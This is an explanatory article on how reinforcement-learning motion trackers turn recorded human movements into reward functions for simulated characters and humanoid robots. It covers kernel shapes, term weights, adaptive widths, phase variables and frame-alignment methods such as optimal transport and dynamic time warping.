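# Turning Expert Demonstrations into Reward Functions: Moving Targets, Tracking Error and Misspecification

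## What does it mean to turn a demonstration into a reward?

In reinforcement learning, motion tracking teaches a simulated character or a robot to move by comparing it with a recording of someone who already moves well. The recording may show a person walking, dancing or turning a cartwheel. A program controls the body, usually in a physics simulator, and at every time step it receives a reward, a number that is higher the closer the body is to where the performer was at that moment. Over millions of steps, training adjusts the program to maximize the total reward.

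With this method, designers don't have to describe good movement in equations, because a recorded walk, for example, already contains the posture, rhythm and arm swing. Writing such equations is hard. *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018), which most current trackers build on, points out that simple objectives such as forward progress or a set speed often produce lopsided gaits and needless limb movements. Extra penalties for effort or hard impacts take considerable human insight to design and often help only modestly.

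### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. The learner, or *agent*, acts in an *environment*, which for a walking character includes its own body, the ground and the laws of motion. The *state* is the situation at one time step, including the angles of the joints, how fast they turn and which way the trunk leans. An *action* is what the agent does next. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action based on the state, and in modern motion tracking it is a neural network. During training, the agent picks actions with some randomness because it can only find better behaviour by varying what it does.

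After each action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a *reward*, a single number. The *reward function* is the formula that computes this number, and it is the main way designers tell the agent what they want. An *episode* is one attempt, from a starting state until time runs out or something such as a fall ends it early.

An agent that took the largest reward available at each step would often do badly, since a good push-off may pay only several steps later. The agent therefore maximises the *return*, the sum of the rewards in an episode, in which a *discount factor* γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, scales down the later ones. For a policy π, the quantity to maximise is the expected discounted return:

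J(π) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … + γ^T·r_T ]

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, T is the last step, and E is the average over the ways an episode can unfold. The discount factor sets how much weight later rewards get. Peng and colleagues set it to 0.95 with thirty decisions a second, so a reward one second away counts about a fifth as much as an immediate one (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (Amadio and Mingo Hoffman, 2026) uses 0.99 with fifty decisions a second, so a reward one second away keeps about 60% of its weight.

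### Three uses of a demonstration

A designer can use a recording of an expert in at least three ways. The most direct is *behaviour cloning*, which copies the expert's actions. A network learns from the recording to predict which action the expert took in each state, much as it would learn to label photographs. This needs no reward and no trial and error.

The weakness of cloning shows when the network has to act on its own. In the *HoloMotion-2 Technical Report*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe how small discrepancies at each step compound until a humanoid robot is in states unlike any in its training data, and its movements become jerky and unstable. To help correct this, they let the student network act for 10 to 50 steps, had a competent teacher take over for 20, and added the teacher's corrections to the data. Even with these corrections, they also added a stage of reinforcement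 learning on a tracking reward, which raised tracking success by over 50% compared with supervised imitation.

*Tracking* rewards the agent for staying near the expert's states and leaves it to find the actions. The recorded sequence of states is the *reference trajectory*. The part of it that applies at a given step is the *target*, and the *tracking error* is the distance between the agent's state and that target. A *tracking reward* falls as the error grows. Because the error is defined for every state, including those the expert never entered, an agent that has drifted off course can still learn which actions bring it back. The agent needs a great deal of practice to learn this way.

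A designer can also try to infer the expert's goal and reward that. In an early example, *Robot learning from demonstration* (1997), a robot arm learned to swing up a pendulum. It derived a reward function from a human demonstration and a model of the task from its own repeated attempts. Copying the demonstrated motion was not enough. The general problem of inferring a reward from demonstrations is now called inverse reinforcement learning. If the recording shows someone walking to a door, a tracking reward favours that walk, while an inferred reward might favour reaching the door by any route.

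Li, Hutter and Krause (2025), in *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations*, complain that researchers use "imitation learning" and "learning from demonstrations" interchangeably for methods with different assumptions. The paper uses "learning from demonstrations" only for methods that derive a reward from recorded states alone, which excludes behaviour cloning.

That distinction determines what data a method can use. Motion capture records a performer's joint angles but not the muscle activations behind them, which would be of little use anyway to a robot with electric motors and a different weight distribution. *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (2019) notes that video also contains states but no actions. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) gives YouTube as an example of a source that becomes usable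 when a method doesn't need action labels.

Tracking can use all of this because the policy learns the actions itself. *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) trained a humanoid controller on 700 hours of motion capture, and the robot also follows movements that a separate model estimates live from a single ordinary camera. Video adds a source of error, since a program must turn pixels into poses before any comparison.

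Behaviour cloning can still be used at a later stage. Liu and colleagues train a student network to copy a motion-tracking controller that runs in simulation and whose motor commands can be recorded.

### One walk, from recording to policy

In *DeepMimic*, Peng and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid on a 1.26-second walking clip that repeats as a cycle. Such a clip is stored as a list of poses. *MimicKit* (Peng, 2025), an open-source collection of these methods, describes a format in which each frame holds the position of the body's root (here the pelvis), the root's rotation and the rotation of every joint. Speeds come from the differences between neighbouring frames. The performer and the character have different bodies, so somebody must first convert the motion to fit the character, a step animators call *retargeting*. The *DeepMimic* humanoid weighs 45 kg, stands 1.62 m tall and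 has 34 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move.

Each pose then serves as a target. The policy acts thirty times a second, so each cycle has about 38 steps. Ten steps into the cycle, the agent's target is the pose the walker held after a third of a second. The reward function measures how far the agent is from the target in its joint angles, joint speeds, hands, feet and centre of mass, and turns these errors into a number between 0 and 1. An agent that stands still while the walker's leg swings forward loses reward, however stable it is.

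Episodes start at random moments of the clip and last up to twenty seconds. If the torso or head touches the ground, the episode ends and the remaining steps earn nothing. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) updates the policy after every 4,096 steps. A second network estimates the expected return from each state. PPO makes an action more likely if it led to a higher return than this estimate and less likely if it led to a lower one, but discourages large changes to these probabilities in a single update.

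Training the walking policy took 61 million steps, or roughly 15,000 batches. This is more than three weeks of simulated time, though training runs of about this length took about two days on an eight-core computer. The trained policy scored 0.985 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible return) to 1 (the highest). A policy trained the same way to do a front flip scored 0.485.

The walking character learned to do more than replay the clip. It could withstand a forward push of 240 newtons at the pelvis for a fifth of a second without falling, although its training included no pushes. Peng later trained a similar walk with the same method and measured an average position error of about 9 millimetres.

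### What the policy controls

In most trackers the policy does not set forces directly. It chooses an angle for each joint, and a simple low-level controller computes the torque, or turning force, that pulls the joint towards that angle. This is a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, and its usual formula is:

torque = k_p × (commanded angle − actual angle) − k_d × joint velocity

The first term acts like a spring and the second like a damper, and the constants k_p and k_d, called gains, set their strength. In *Learning Locomotion Skills Using DeepRL*, Peng and van de Panne (2016) compared commanded angles with direct torques, commanded joint velocities and muscle activations on a two-dimensional biped, dog and raptor. Policies that commanded angles learned fastest on five of seven motions, while policies that set torques directly finished among the worst on all seven.

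To hold the robot up, the policy must command angles that differ from the recorded ones. By the formula above, a motionless joint that sits exactly at its commanded angle receives no torque, and a leg without torque buckles. With a k_p of 99 newton-metres per radian, the value that Amadio and Mingo Hoffman use, a robot knee holding up a load of 20 newton-metres needs a command about 12 degrees away from where the knee should be.

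*BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) treats the commanded joint angles as a way to produce torque, not as poses to reach. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman let the policy output corrections to the recorded angles. When they had it correct a fixed standing posture instead, errors in body pose rose by only 5 to 6%, so the policy can apparently learn most of what it needs to output without starting from the recorded angles.

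### From animation to humanoid robots

Making a system follow a reference signal is a standard problem in control theory, and animators were working on it well before deep learning. According to Peng and colleagues, controllers for two-dimensional walking figures imitated reference motions by the mid-2000s, and by 2010 controllers with explicit models of the body did the same for three-dimensional humanoids. A system named SAMCON later reproduced acrobatics, but it needed many components and a complicated procedure. In 2016, Peng and van de Panne were already training neural networks on a weighted sum of tracking terms. *DeepMimic* combined mostly familiar parts into a method that worked for two dozen humanoid skills, from crawling to backflips, with one reward formula.

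Liao and colleagues later applied the same kind of reward to robots. They added three penalties, for straining joint limits, jerky commands and the robot hitting itself, and had a real humanoid sprint and turn cartwheels. Luo and colleagues trained one controller for 21,000 GPU hours, and it completed 123 of 124 motions on a physical robot. With much less computation, about 25 hours on a single GPU, Amadio and Mingo Hoffman trained a policy on 11,151 motions that got through all 1,024 test motions in simulation without falling. In *MimicAll*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to control 4,096 different bodies from 16 families of humanoid.

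*DeepMimic* mostly needed a new policy for each clip, and single policies have come to cover far more clips since 2018. The reward has changed much less. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues replaced PPO with a method that passes gradients through a learned model of the physics, but nearly all the positive terms in their reward are still exponentials of squared tracking errors.

### Misspecification and reward hacking

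A reward function is its designers' attempt to write down what they want. *Misspecification* is a mismatch between what they wrote and what they want. *Reward hacking* is scoring well on the written reward through behaviour the designers did not want.

Peng and colleagues saw a mild case of misspecification when they removed the recording from a ball-throwing task and rewarded the character only for hitting the target. The character ran at the target with the ball and succeeded in 93% of trials, compared with 75% for a character that also had to imitate a baseball pitcher. The recording had supplied the requirement that the ball be thrown, which the task reward left out. But people also have to design a tracking reward. They choose which features of the body to compare and how much each should count, and Peng and colleagues list this hand-made measure of similarity among the limitations of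 their method.

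## How does each recorded frame become a number the agent can maximise?

A recorded frame holds dozens of joint angles, but the agent maximises a single number. To produce that number, designers choose which body features to compare, choose a distance measure for each, convert each distance into a score with a function called a *kernel*, and combine the scores.

### Four terms and their coefficients

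The reward in *DeepMimic* is a weighted sum of four scores:

r = 0.65·r_pose + 0.1·r_velocity + 0.15·r_end-effector + 0.1·r_centre-of-mass

All four use the same kernel, exp(−k × squared error), which equals 1 when the error is zero and falls towards 0 as the error grows. The weights add up to 1, so the reward also lies between 0 and 1. In the table, "combined error" means the square root of the summed squared errors over all the joints or limbs in a term.

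| Term | What it compares | Weight | k | Combined error at which the score is 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | orientation of each joint, in radians | 0.65 | 2 | 0.71 rad (41°) |
| Velocity | turning speed of each joint, in radians per second | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.2 rad/s |
| End-effector | position of each hand and foot, in metres | 0.15 | 40 | 16 cm |
| Centre of mass | position of the body's balance point, in metres | 0.1 | 10 | 32 cm |

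For the pose term, the distance between two orientations is the angle of the single rotation that takes one to the other. Subtracting the angles directly would put 359° and 1° far apart, although they differ by only 2°. Peng and colleagues square these distances and add them up over the joints. The humanoid has twelve joints, and if each is 10° off, the pose score is 0.48. One joint 35° off, with the other eleven perfect, gives about the same score, though a viewer would probably notice the single bad joint first. Summing also makes the term stricter for bodies with more joints. The dragon in the same paper has 31, and an error of 10° at each would give 0.15 by this formula.

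An agent in the right pose but moving at the wrong speed will be in the wrong pose a moment later. The velocity term lowers its reward before that happens. The velocity coefficient is small mainly because joint speeds in radians per second are larger numbers than joint angles in radians. The coefficients carry units, so their sizes do not show which term is strictest.

The end-effector term covers the positions of the hands and feet, where small joint-angle errors add up along a limb. On a leg 80 cm long, an error of 5° at the hip moves the foot by 7 cm, enough to make it hit the ground early. The centre-of-mass term covers the position of the body, which joint angles leave out. A character could tuck and extend its limbs in perfect time with a backflip without jumping high enough to complete one.

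Later rewards often compare more features. In *KungfuBot*, Xie, Han and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot on kung fu and dance moves with ten tracking terms. One covers only the head and hands and has the largest weight, 1.6. Another depends on the joint with the largest error, which addresses the weakness of a sum described above. A third rewards the robot for having each foot on or off the ground at the same moments as in the recording. In tests on three motions, this contact term reduced errors in foot contact and improved other measures of tracking.

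### The coefficient sets both precision and reach

If both hands and both feet are 5 cm from where they should be, the squared errors add up to 4 × 0.05² = 0.01. Multiplying by 40 gives 0.4, so the end-effector score is exp(−0.4), or about 0.67. At 10 cm each the score is 0.20, and at 20 cm it is 0.002.

The agent improves by finding that one attempt earned more reward than another. Bringing all four limbs from 10 cm to 5 cm from their targets raises the total reward by 0.07. Bringing them from 30 cm to 20 cm, twice as large a correction, raises it by only 0.00025, which the random variation between attempts will easily hide. Far from the target, the reward curve is nearly flat, so the agent gets almost no indication of which way to go.

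The curve also flattens close to the target, so removing the last centimetre of error adds little reward. With a squared error, the curve is steepest at a combined error of 1/√(2k). For k = 40, that is 11 cm, or between 5 and 6 cm for each limb if all four are equally far off.

A different k moves the whole curve:

| Each hand and foot off by | k = 4 | k = 40 | k = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
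| 5 cm | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 10 cm | 0.85 | 0.20 | below 0.000001 |
| 20 cm | 0.53 | 0.002 | practically 0 |

With k = 4, an agent 20 cm off can still clearly increase its reward by moving closer, but one 5 cm off already earns nearly the full reward. With k = 400, the reward differs greatly between errors of 2 cm and 5 cm, but an agent that starts 10 cm away gets no usable signal. The designer wants both precision near the target and a useful signal far from it, but increasing k improves the first and weakens the second.

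Peng and colleagues use a much wider kernel when the agent has to start far from its target. In a task where the character must kick or punch a ball-shaped target 60 to 80 cm from its body, k is 4. A foot 70 cm from the target scores 0.14 with this kernel and almost zero at k = 40. The narrow kernel works for tracking because training episodes begin in poses taken from the reference trajectory, where the errors are close to zero. A fall also ends the episode, so the agent spends little time on the flat part of the curve.

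A kernel can also penalise errors in only one direction. When Peng and colleagues reward a character for travelling at a set speed, the score falls if the character is too slow but stays at 1 if it is too fast.

### Kernels of other shapes

Xie and colleagues prefer the popular exponential to a plain negative error because it is bounded, which helps keep training stable, and because it makes weights easy to interpret. If every score lies between 0 and 1, a term's weight is the most that term can contribute.

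Smyrnakis, Karakostas and Cotton (2024), in *Advancing Monocular Video-Based Gait Analysis Using Motion Imitation with Physics-Based Simulation*, tried an exponential reward and one based on squared error. They wanted to measure how patients walk, many of them children with cerebral palsy, from ordinary video. Estimates made directly from video can be physically impossible, so they trained a simulated pair of legs to reproduce each patient's walk. In their formulas, E stands for a sum of squared errors:

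r_exp = α₀ · exp(−5·E_angle) · exp(−2.5·E_position) · exp(−0.17·E_velocity)

r_mse = 8 − 2.5·E_angle − 3.9·E_position − 20·E_velocity − 0.005·(size of action)²

Without the constant 8 in the second formula, every step would bring a negative reward, and an agent could improve its total by falling over early. Smyrnakis and colleagues also ended an episode whenever the reward became negative, which happened when the penalties for error exceeded 8.

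The squared-error formula gives a strong signal to an agent that is doing badly, while the exponential gives one to an agent that is already close. The angle term covers six joints (the hips, knees and ankles). If everything else is perfect, bringing all six from 30° off to 20° off gains 29% of the maximum reward under the squared-error formula but less than 3% under the exponential. Going from 10° off to a perfect match gains 6% under the squared-error formula and 60% under the exponential.

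Smyrnakis and colleagues treated the choice as a setting to tune, along with the learning rate, the network sizes and the way the policy controls the joints. Many combinations trained slowly or gave very poor results. Their two formulas also differ in their coefficients, and only the second penalises effort, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the kernel's shape.

Jenelten, He and colleagues (2024), in *DTC*, use two kernels in one reward. They trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to follow a planner, a program that continually computes where the body and feet should go. For the body, they use the familiar exponential of a squared error. They call this "soft" tracking because the robot can score highly without a perfect match. For the feet, which must land on stepping stones and narrow beams, they use a logarithm:

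r_foot = −ln(distance² + ε)

The small constant ε keeps the value finite when the distance is zero. Until the distance is small enough for ε to matter, halving it adds about 1.4 to the reward, whether from 40 cm to 20 cm or from 4 cm to 2 cm. The logarithm therefore still rewards progress when the foot is far from its target, and it grows steeper as the foot gets closer. Jenelten and colleagues call the foot reward "hard" tracking because it reaches its maximum only when the error is zero. On flat ground, the feet landed 2.3 cm from their targets on average, which is precise but does not show that an exponential would have done worse.

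The shape of the kernel also affects the order in which an agent learns the parts of a movement. Early in training, errors are usually small at the start of a trajectory and large towards the end. Jenelten and colleagues reason that, with an exponential, the later parts lie on the flat stretch of the curve, so the agent improves the start first. Once the error there is small, the curve is flat there too, so the agent moves on to the middle and finally the end. A logarithm would keep favouring the start because its slope is steepest at small errors. A linear penalty has the same slope everywhere, so the agent would work on the whole trajectory at once. This argument is based on the slopes of the curves and not on a comparison of trained policies, but it matches the arithmetic above.

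Because the foot reward is steep near the target, a robot that received it at every time step could gain by dragging a planted foot towards the exact spot. Jenelten and colleagues therefore give the reward at most once per foot in each gait cycle, and only when the plan has the foot on the ground and a force is acting on the foot.

*KungfuAthleteBot* (2026), a system for teaching humanoids athletic moves from video, lists a reward term with another shape, the cosine of the difference between the desired and actual angle of the joint with the largest error. The cosine is still falling at 90°, so it gives a strong signal even when a joint is badly wrong. But it hardly distinguishes small errors from very small ones, since an error of 10° still scores 0.98.

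### Adding scores or multiplying them

Peng and colleagues add their scores, while the exponential reward of Smyrnakis and colleagues multiplies them, and the two methods can give very different results. A *DeepMimic* humanoid might have each joint 10° off and turning 1 radian per second too fast or too slow, each hand and foot 10 cm off, and its centre of mass 5 cm off. Its scores for these four errors would be 0.48, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.98, giving a weighted sum of 0.47 and a plain product of 0.03. If the agent then placed its hands and feet perfectly, the sum would rise to 0.59, and the product would rise fivefold to 0.14.

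If the feature scores are added, an agent can give up on one feature and lose no more than that feature's weight. A *DeepMimic* character that ignored its hands and feet could still get a reward of up to 0.85 per step, if the rest of its body could somehow match the recording. Multiplying the scores means that one very low score makes the whole reward low, so the agent has to get every feature roughly right at once.

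That strictness makes the start of training harder. If the velocity score is 0.001, an improvement in pose raises the reward by only a thousandth of what it would if the velocity score were 1. Weights also can't change the balance between features in a product, because scaling one factor scales the entire reward. Since exp(−a) × exp(−b) = exp(−(a + b)), the product is a single kernel applied to one combined error, and only the coefficients inside the exponent determine how much each feature matters.

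### Targets fixed in the room and targets that move with the body

The designer also has to decide where the target is. Peng and colleagues compare the character's hands and feet with their recorded positions in the world. Suppose a character copies a walk perfectly but has fallen half a metre behind. Under the published formula, it still earns 0.75 for pose and velocity, but the end-effector term drops to almost zero and the centre-of-mass term contributes less than 0.01. To recover the lost reward, the character would have to walk faster than the recording, which lowers its pose and velocity scores while it catches up.

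Robots often drift like this because real floors and motors behave differently from simulated ones, and because designers push the robot during training to make it robust. Liao and colleagues therefore move the target along with the robot. They choose an anchor body, typically the pelvis or torso, and slide the recorded pose horizontally to align its anchor with the robot's. Then they turn the pose about the vertical axis to face the same way as the robot. They keep the recorded height and lean. A robot that has drifted a metre to the left therefore loses no reward for its position, but one that stands too low or leans too far forward earns less.

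They compare four quantities for a selected set of body parts: position, rotation, linear velocity and angular velocity. For each quantity, they average the squared error over the body parts and apply the kernel

exp(−average squared error / σ²)

and then add up the four scores with equal weights, so that a perfect match earns 4. The scale σ is a nominal error, the size of deviation at which a score falls to 0.37. Each quantity has its own σ, which Liao and colleagues set by experiment and then kept the same for every motion. Because they average where *DeepMimic* sums, comparing more body parts does not make the reward stricter.

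As written, their formula shifts and rotates the target positions but leaves the target velocities as recorded. A robot that has veered off by 20° should therefore hold its limbs relative to its new heading while moving in the recorded direction, which gives it some incentive to turn back. Designers who care about the robot's place in the room can add a score for the anchor's global position and rotation.

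Smyrnakis and colleagues made a similar choice. They measured joint positions relative to the pelvis so that a mistake early in a trial would not lower the reward for the rest of it, and they kept velocities in the world frame. A simulated patient who falls behind can then earn full reward again by walking at the right speed.

Body-relative targets work well for a dance, where half a metre of drift hardly matters. They are much less suitable for sitting down on a chair, because the same drift would make the robot miss the chair and land on the floor while still scoring very highly. The optional anchor score would help in that case.

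### Rewarding the object instead of the body

When the point of a movement is to move something else, a designer can leave the body out of the reward. Human2Sim2Robot, a 2025 method that trains a robot hand from one human demonstration, compares only the object with the recording. Its designers fix several anchor points to the object. At each step they measure how far each point is from its place in the demonstration, add these distances up to get d, and give the reward

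r = exp(−α·d)

Three points that do not lie on a line fix both the position and the orientation of an object, so a single distance covers both. Rotation counts for more when the points lie farther from the object's centre. If they are 10 cm from the centre, turning the object by 30° moves each of them by up to about 5 cm. At 20 cm, the same turn counts twice as much.

The distance in this formula is not squared, so the slope is steepest at zero, and closing the last centimetre raises the reward more than closing any other. The reward is still nearly flat at large distances, and if the hand never touches the object, this term alone gives no signal about how to reach it.

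The reward doesn't specify which fingers touch the object, how firmly they grip or what path the arm takes. This is useful when the robot's hand has a different number of fingers from the demonstrator's, because there is then no obvious way to match their finger positions. But it also permits any grip that moves the object correctly, including one that would scratch it. The reward can also penalise object movements that don't matter. For example, rotating a plain tin can about its own axis moves the anchor points and lowers the reward.

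### Adjusting the width during training

A beginner needs a wide kernel to get any signal, and a nearly finished policy needs a narrow one to keep improving, so some methods narrow the kernel as training goes on. Xie and colleagues write the score as

r(x) = exp(−x/σ)

where x is the tracking error, usually a mean of squared errors, and σ, which they call the tracking factor, sets the width. At a given error x, the slope of this curve is exp(−x/σ)/σ, and it is greatest when σ equals x. For an error of 0.01, the slope is 37 with σ = 0.01. It is only 9 if σ is ten times larger, and 0.05 if σ is ten times smaller. The best width for learning is therefore about the size of the agent's current error, and a width that is too narrow does far more damage than one that is too wide.

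Xie and colleagues reach the same rule by a more elaborate route, with one optimisation problem inside another. In the inner problem, a policy settles on the errors x₁ to x_N along a motion that maximise its tracking reward plus R, which stands for everything else that affects it, such as physics and penalties. In the outer problem, the designer picks the σ that makes the sum of those errors as small as possible. They assume that R is linear in the errors, differentiate the solution of the inner problem with respect to σ, and set the result to zero. This gives

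σ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

so the best width is the average error of the trained policy.

The derivation has a gap. With a linear R, the inner objective curves upwards in every error, so the point where its slope is zero is a minimum, and a policy that maximises reward would not settle there. At that point, the pull of the tracking reward balances whatever pushes the agent away from the target, such as a penalty on effort. An agent with a smaller error gains by getting closer, while one with a larger error gains by giving up on tracking. For a single step, setting σ equal to the error at the balance point puts that point as far from the target as possible. The rule is sensible because it lets the reward draw the agent closer from the widest range of errors, but it is not proven to minimise the final error.

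Nobody knows the final error in advance, so Xie and colleagues estimate it during training. They keep a running average x̂ of the recent error and apply at every step

σ ← min(σ, x̂)

The width starts large and can only shrink. As the policy improves, x̂ falls and the kernel narrows, which rewards further improvement. Each exponential term has its own width, σ. For body position, σ started at 0.015 (an error of about 12 cm) and ended between 0.0007 and 0.0025 (roughly 3 to 5 cm), depending on the motion. For body rotation, it fell from 0.1 to 0.005 on a Bruce Lee pose but barely changed on a series of punches. Suitable fixed values would have been hard to guess in advance.

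Xie and colleagues tested the mechanism by comparing it with four fixed sets of widths on four motions. The coarse and medium sets were fairly wide. The upper and lower sets roughly matched the largest and smallest widths the adaptive runs had ended with. The table gives the average position error in the room, in millimetres, over three training runs each.

| Motion | Adaptive | Coarse | Medium | Upper | Lower |
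|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jab punches | 44 | 64 | 51 | 46 | 49 |
| Charleston dance | 95 | 119 | 84 | 87 | 359 |
| Roundhouse kick | 53 | 77 | 63 | 55 | 70 |
| Bruce Lee pose | 196 | 239 | 470 | 251 | 158 |

The adaptive widths came first on two motions and did worse than a fixed set on the other two. On the punches, the kick and the Charleston, the gaps to the best or next-best fixed set are either small compared with the variation between runs or close to it. Adapting the widths mainly helped avoid very poor results. For example, the lower set was the best choice for the Bruce Lee pose but nearly four times worse than the adaptive widths on the Charleston. Adaptive widths also save the designer a search, and two of the fixed sets drew on the results of that search.

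The Bruce Lee pose also shows a limit of the rule. The adaptive width for body position stopped at 0.0025 because the policy's error stopped falling, but a fixed width of 0.0003 produced a better policy. Setting the width from the current policy's average error is safe, but on this motion it left the width too large.

Xie and colleagues also report an error of 53 mm on easy motions, against 234 mm for OmniH2O and 588 mm for ExBody2, two earlier humanoid trackers. They credit the adaptive widths, but those systems differ from theirs in many other ways. The comparison with fixed widths is better evidence, and it shows much smaller gains.

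## How does the agent know which target applies, and what if it is early or late?

A kernel compares the agent with one target, and the target changes as the recording plays, so the reward depends on the time as well as on the body's state. Suppose a walker's left thigh is 25° forward and the right thigh 25° back, and half a cycle later the legs have swapped positions. A character that matches the first pose at the start gets a pose score of 1 from the *DeepMimic* formula. If it still holds that pose half a cycle later, both hips are 50° off and the score is below 0.05, however well the other joints match.

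### Why the body alone is not enough information

Reinforcement learning normally assumes the Markov property, which means that the current state and action contain everything that affects the next state and the reward. This assumption fails when the target moves and the policy sees only the agent's body. For example, if the performer in a clip stands still for two seconds and then jumps, the agent should stay where it is at half a second and start to jump at two seconds, even though its body is in exactly the same state at both times.

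A policy that receives the same input in both cases must do the same thing or choose at random. If it acted thirty times a second and jumped with a chance of 1 in 60 at each step, it would wait two seconds on average, but it would jump within a tenth of a second of the right moment in only about 4% of attempts. The network that estimates the expected return has the same problem, because it must give one estimate for two situations with different expected returns.

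The repair is to add time to the state. Designers usually express it as a phase variable φ, which is 0 at the start of the clip and 1 at the end, and advance it at each step by

φ ← φ + Δt / T

where Δt is the length of a step and T is the length of the clip. The reward is now a function of the pair (body, φ), and the next pair depends only on the current pair and the action. The Markov property holds again, so ordinary algorithms apply. For the 1.26-second walk in *DeepMimic*, φ grows by about 0.026 per step, and Peng and colleagues reset it to 0 after each cycle.

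In a walk, the agent can already estimate the phase well from the positions and speeds of the legs. But it can't determine from them whether it is late, because a character that walks perfectly half a second behind the recording goes through the same body states as one that is on time.

Solano-Carrillo and Stoppe (2023) had a problem of this kind in *Learning Representative Trajectories of Dynamical Systems via Domain-Adaptive Imitation*, where they trained agents to reproduce paths, with ship traffic as the eventual application. In early experiments, an agent took the same actions whatever its state, so they gave it a representation of time. They also changed another input, so this is an informal observation rather than a controlled test.

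### A number, a pose or a preview

A phase variable is the smallest addition that works, but it only has meaning for a particular clip. The network has to learn during training which pose belongs to φ = 0.4, and it cannot follow a clip it wasn't trained on. When Peng and colleagues trained one policy on four different flips, they had to add an input identifying which flip to perform. They also repeated the first and last frames of the clips so that all four cycles were the same length.

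Designers can instead give the policy the current target itself. In *Spherical Latent Motion Prior for Physics-Based Simulated Humanoid Control* (2026), the policy receives the state of its body and a goal derived from the reference motion at every step. One policy can then follow many clips without having to store their targets. The current target is enough to work out the current reward, but not always enough to prepare for the next target, because a performer may be standing still both before a jump and before a wave.

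A window of future targets solves this. *ATHLETE* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) taught a humanoid robot to play tennis, using a window of twelve future reference states during training. One network compressed the window into a short summary, and a second learned to estimate that summary from the recent movements of the robot and the ball. The robot therefore needs no reference motion on the court. If a policy does need the window at run time, the future targets must be available, so a robot copying a live performer has to copy with a delay.

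The policy in *Towards Adaptable Humanoid Control via Adaptive Motion Tracking* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes both the current target and the phase as input.

### What a tenth of a second costs

An agent that knows the time can still be late. Suppose a runner's hands, feet and centre of mass all move forward at 1.5 metres per second, and the runner reproduces the recording perfectly but 0.1 seconds late. Each hand and foot is 15 cm from its target. The four squared errors add up to 4 × 0.15² = 0.09, so the end-effector score is exp(−40 × 0.09) = exp(−3.6), or about 3% of its maximum.

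| Late by | Each hand and foot off by | End-effector score | Centre-of-mass score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.033 s (one step) | 5 cm | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 s | 7.5 cm | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 s | 15 cm | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 s | 30 cm | below 0.000001 | 0.41 |

Real limbs move at different speeds. If one foot is on the ground and the other swings forward at 3 metres per second, a delay of 0.1 seconds puts the swinging foot 30 cm off, and that error alone brings the score down to 0.03. The kernel's tolerance is a fixed distance, so the tolerable delay shrinks as the movement gets faster. At 6 metres per second, the runner would lose the same 97% by being 0.025 seconds late, which is less than one step of the policy.

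Targets that move along with the body, like those in *BeyondMimic*, remove the error in the runner's position, but the arms and legs are still a tenth of a second behind the target pose.

The runner can make up 0.1 seconds by running 10% faster for a second, but other delays are harder to recover from. Someone pushed while walking may take an extra step to stay upright. A character that did this would be half a cycle out of phase, with the wrong foot forward, and its pose score would be below 0.05 until it skipped a step or otherwise changed its rhythm. In a somersault, gravity determines how long the fall takes, so the character can do little to catch up in the air.

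The first limitation *DeepMimic* lists is that its phase variable advances linearly with time, which restricts the policy's ability to adjust its timing. Peng and colleagues expect that removing this limitation could make recoveries more natural and flexible.

A fixed clock is still right when timing is part of the task, as in a dance to music. It also makes delays measurable. *MotionSkill* (2026) converts one walking video into references for ten simulated two-legged robots and keeps them all on the video's clock, which shows how far each robot lags.

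### Matching frames without a clock

Solano-Carrillo and Stoppe explain that control engineers distinguish *trajectory tracking*, where the reference is timed, from *path following*, where only its shape matters. A reward for path following needs a rule other than timing for deciding which recorded frame to compare with each frame of the agent's attempt.

The simplest rule is to use the recorded frame nearest to the agent's current pose as the target. An agent that is late then loses no reward, but neither does one that holds the first pose for the whole episode, since it always matches a recorded frame perfectly.

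*Optimal transport* prevents this by giving every recorded frame an equal share of the matching. If the agent's attempt and the recording both have T frames, the method looks for a table of weights μ(i, j), which say how much of agent frame i goes to recorded frame j. Each row and each column of the table must add up to 1/T. Among all such tables, it picks the one with the lowest total cost, and the reward for agent frame i is

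r_i = −Σ_j c(i, j) · μ(i, j)

where c(i, j) is the distance between the two frames. In the studies below, the frames are images, and c compares the features that a pretrained image network extracts from them. An agent that holds one pose now does badly, because most of its frames have to match recorded frames that look different.

*Dynamic time warping* instead keeps the frames in order. It matches the first frame with the first and the last with the last. In between, it can stay on a frame in either sequence while advancing through the other, but it can never go back. Research on helicopter aerobatics has used a related alignment to combine several demonstrations.

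The differences show up in a recording of six distinct frames, A to F. The table counts the mismatched pairs under each rule.

| Agent's frames | Fixed clock | Nearest frame | Optimal transport | Time warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A A B C D E (one frame late) | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| F E D C B A (backwards) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| A B B B B B (stuck at B) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Optimal transport gives a perfect score to an agent that performs the demonstration in reverse, as Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward*. They also point out that the reward for a step depends on what the agent does later, because later frames change the best matching. The same action in the same state can therefore earn different rewards in two attempts, even if the state includes the time.

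Ignoring order has caused problems in practice. In *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the matchings from their own training runs and found early agent frames paired with late stages of the demonstration, and late frames with early stages. Agents trained on rewards from these matchings learned undesirable behaviour.

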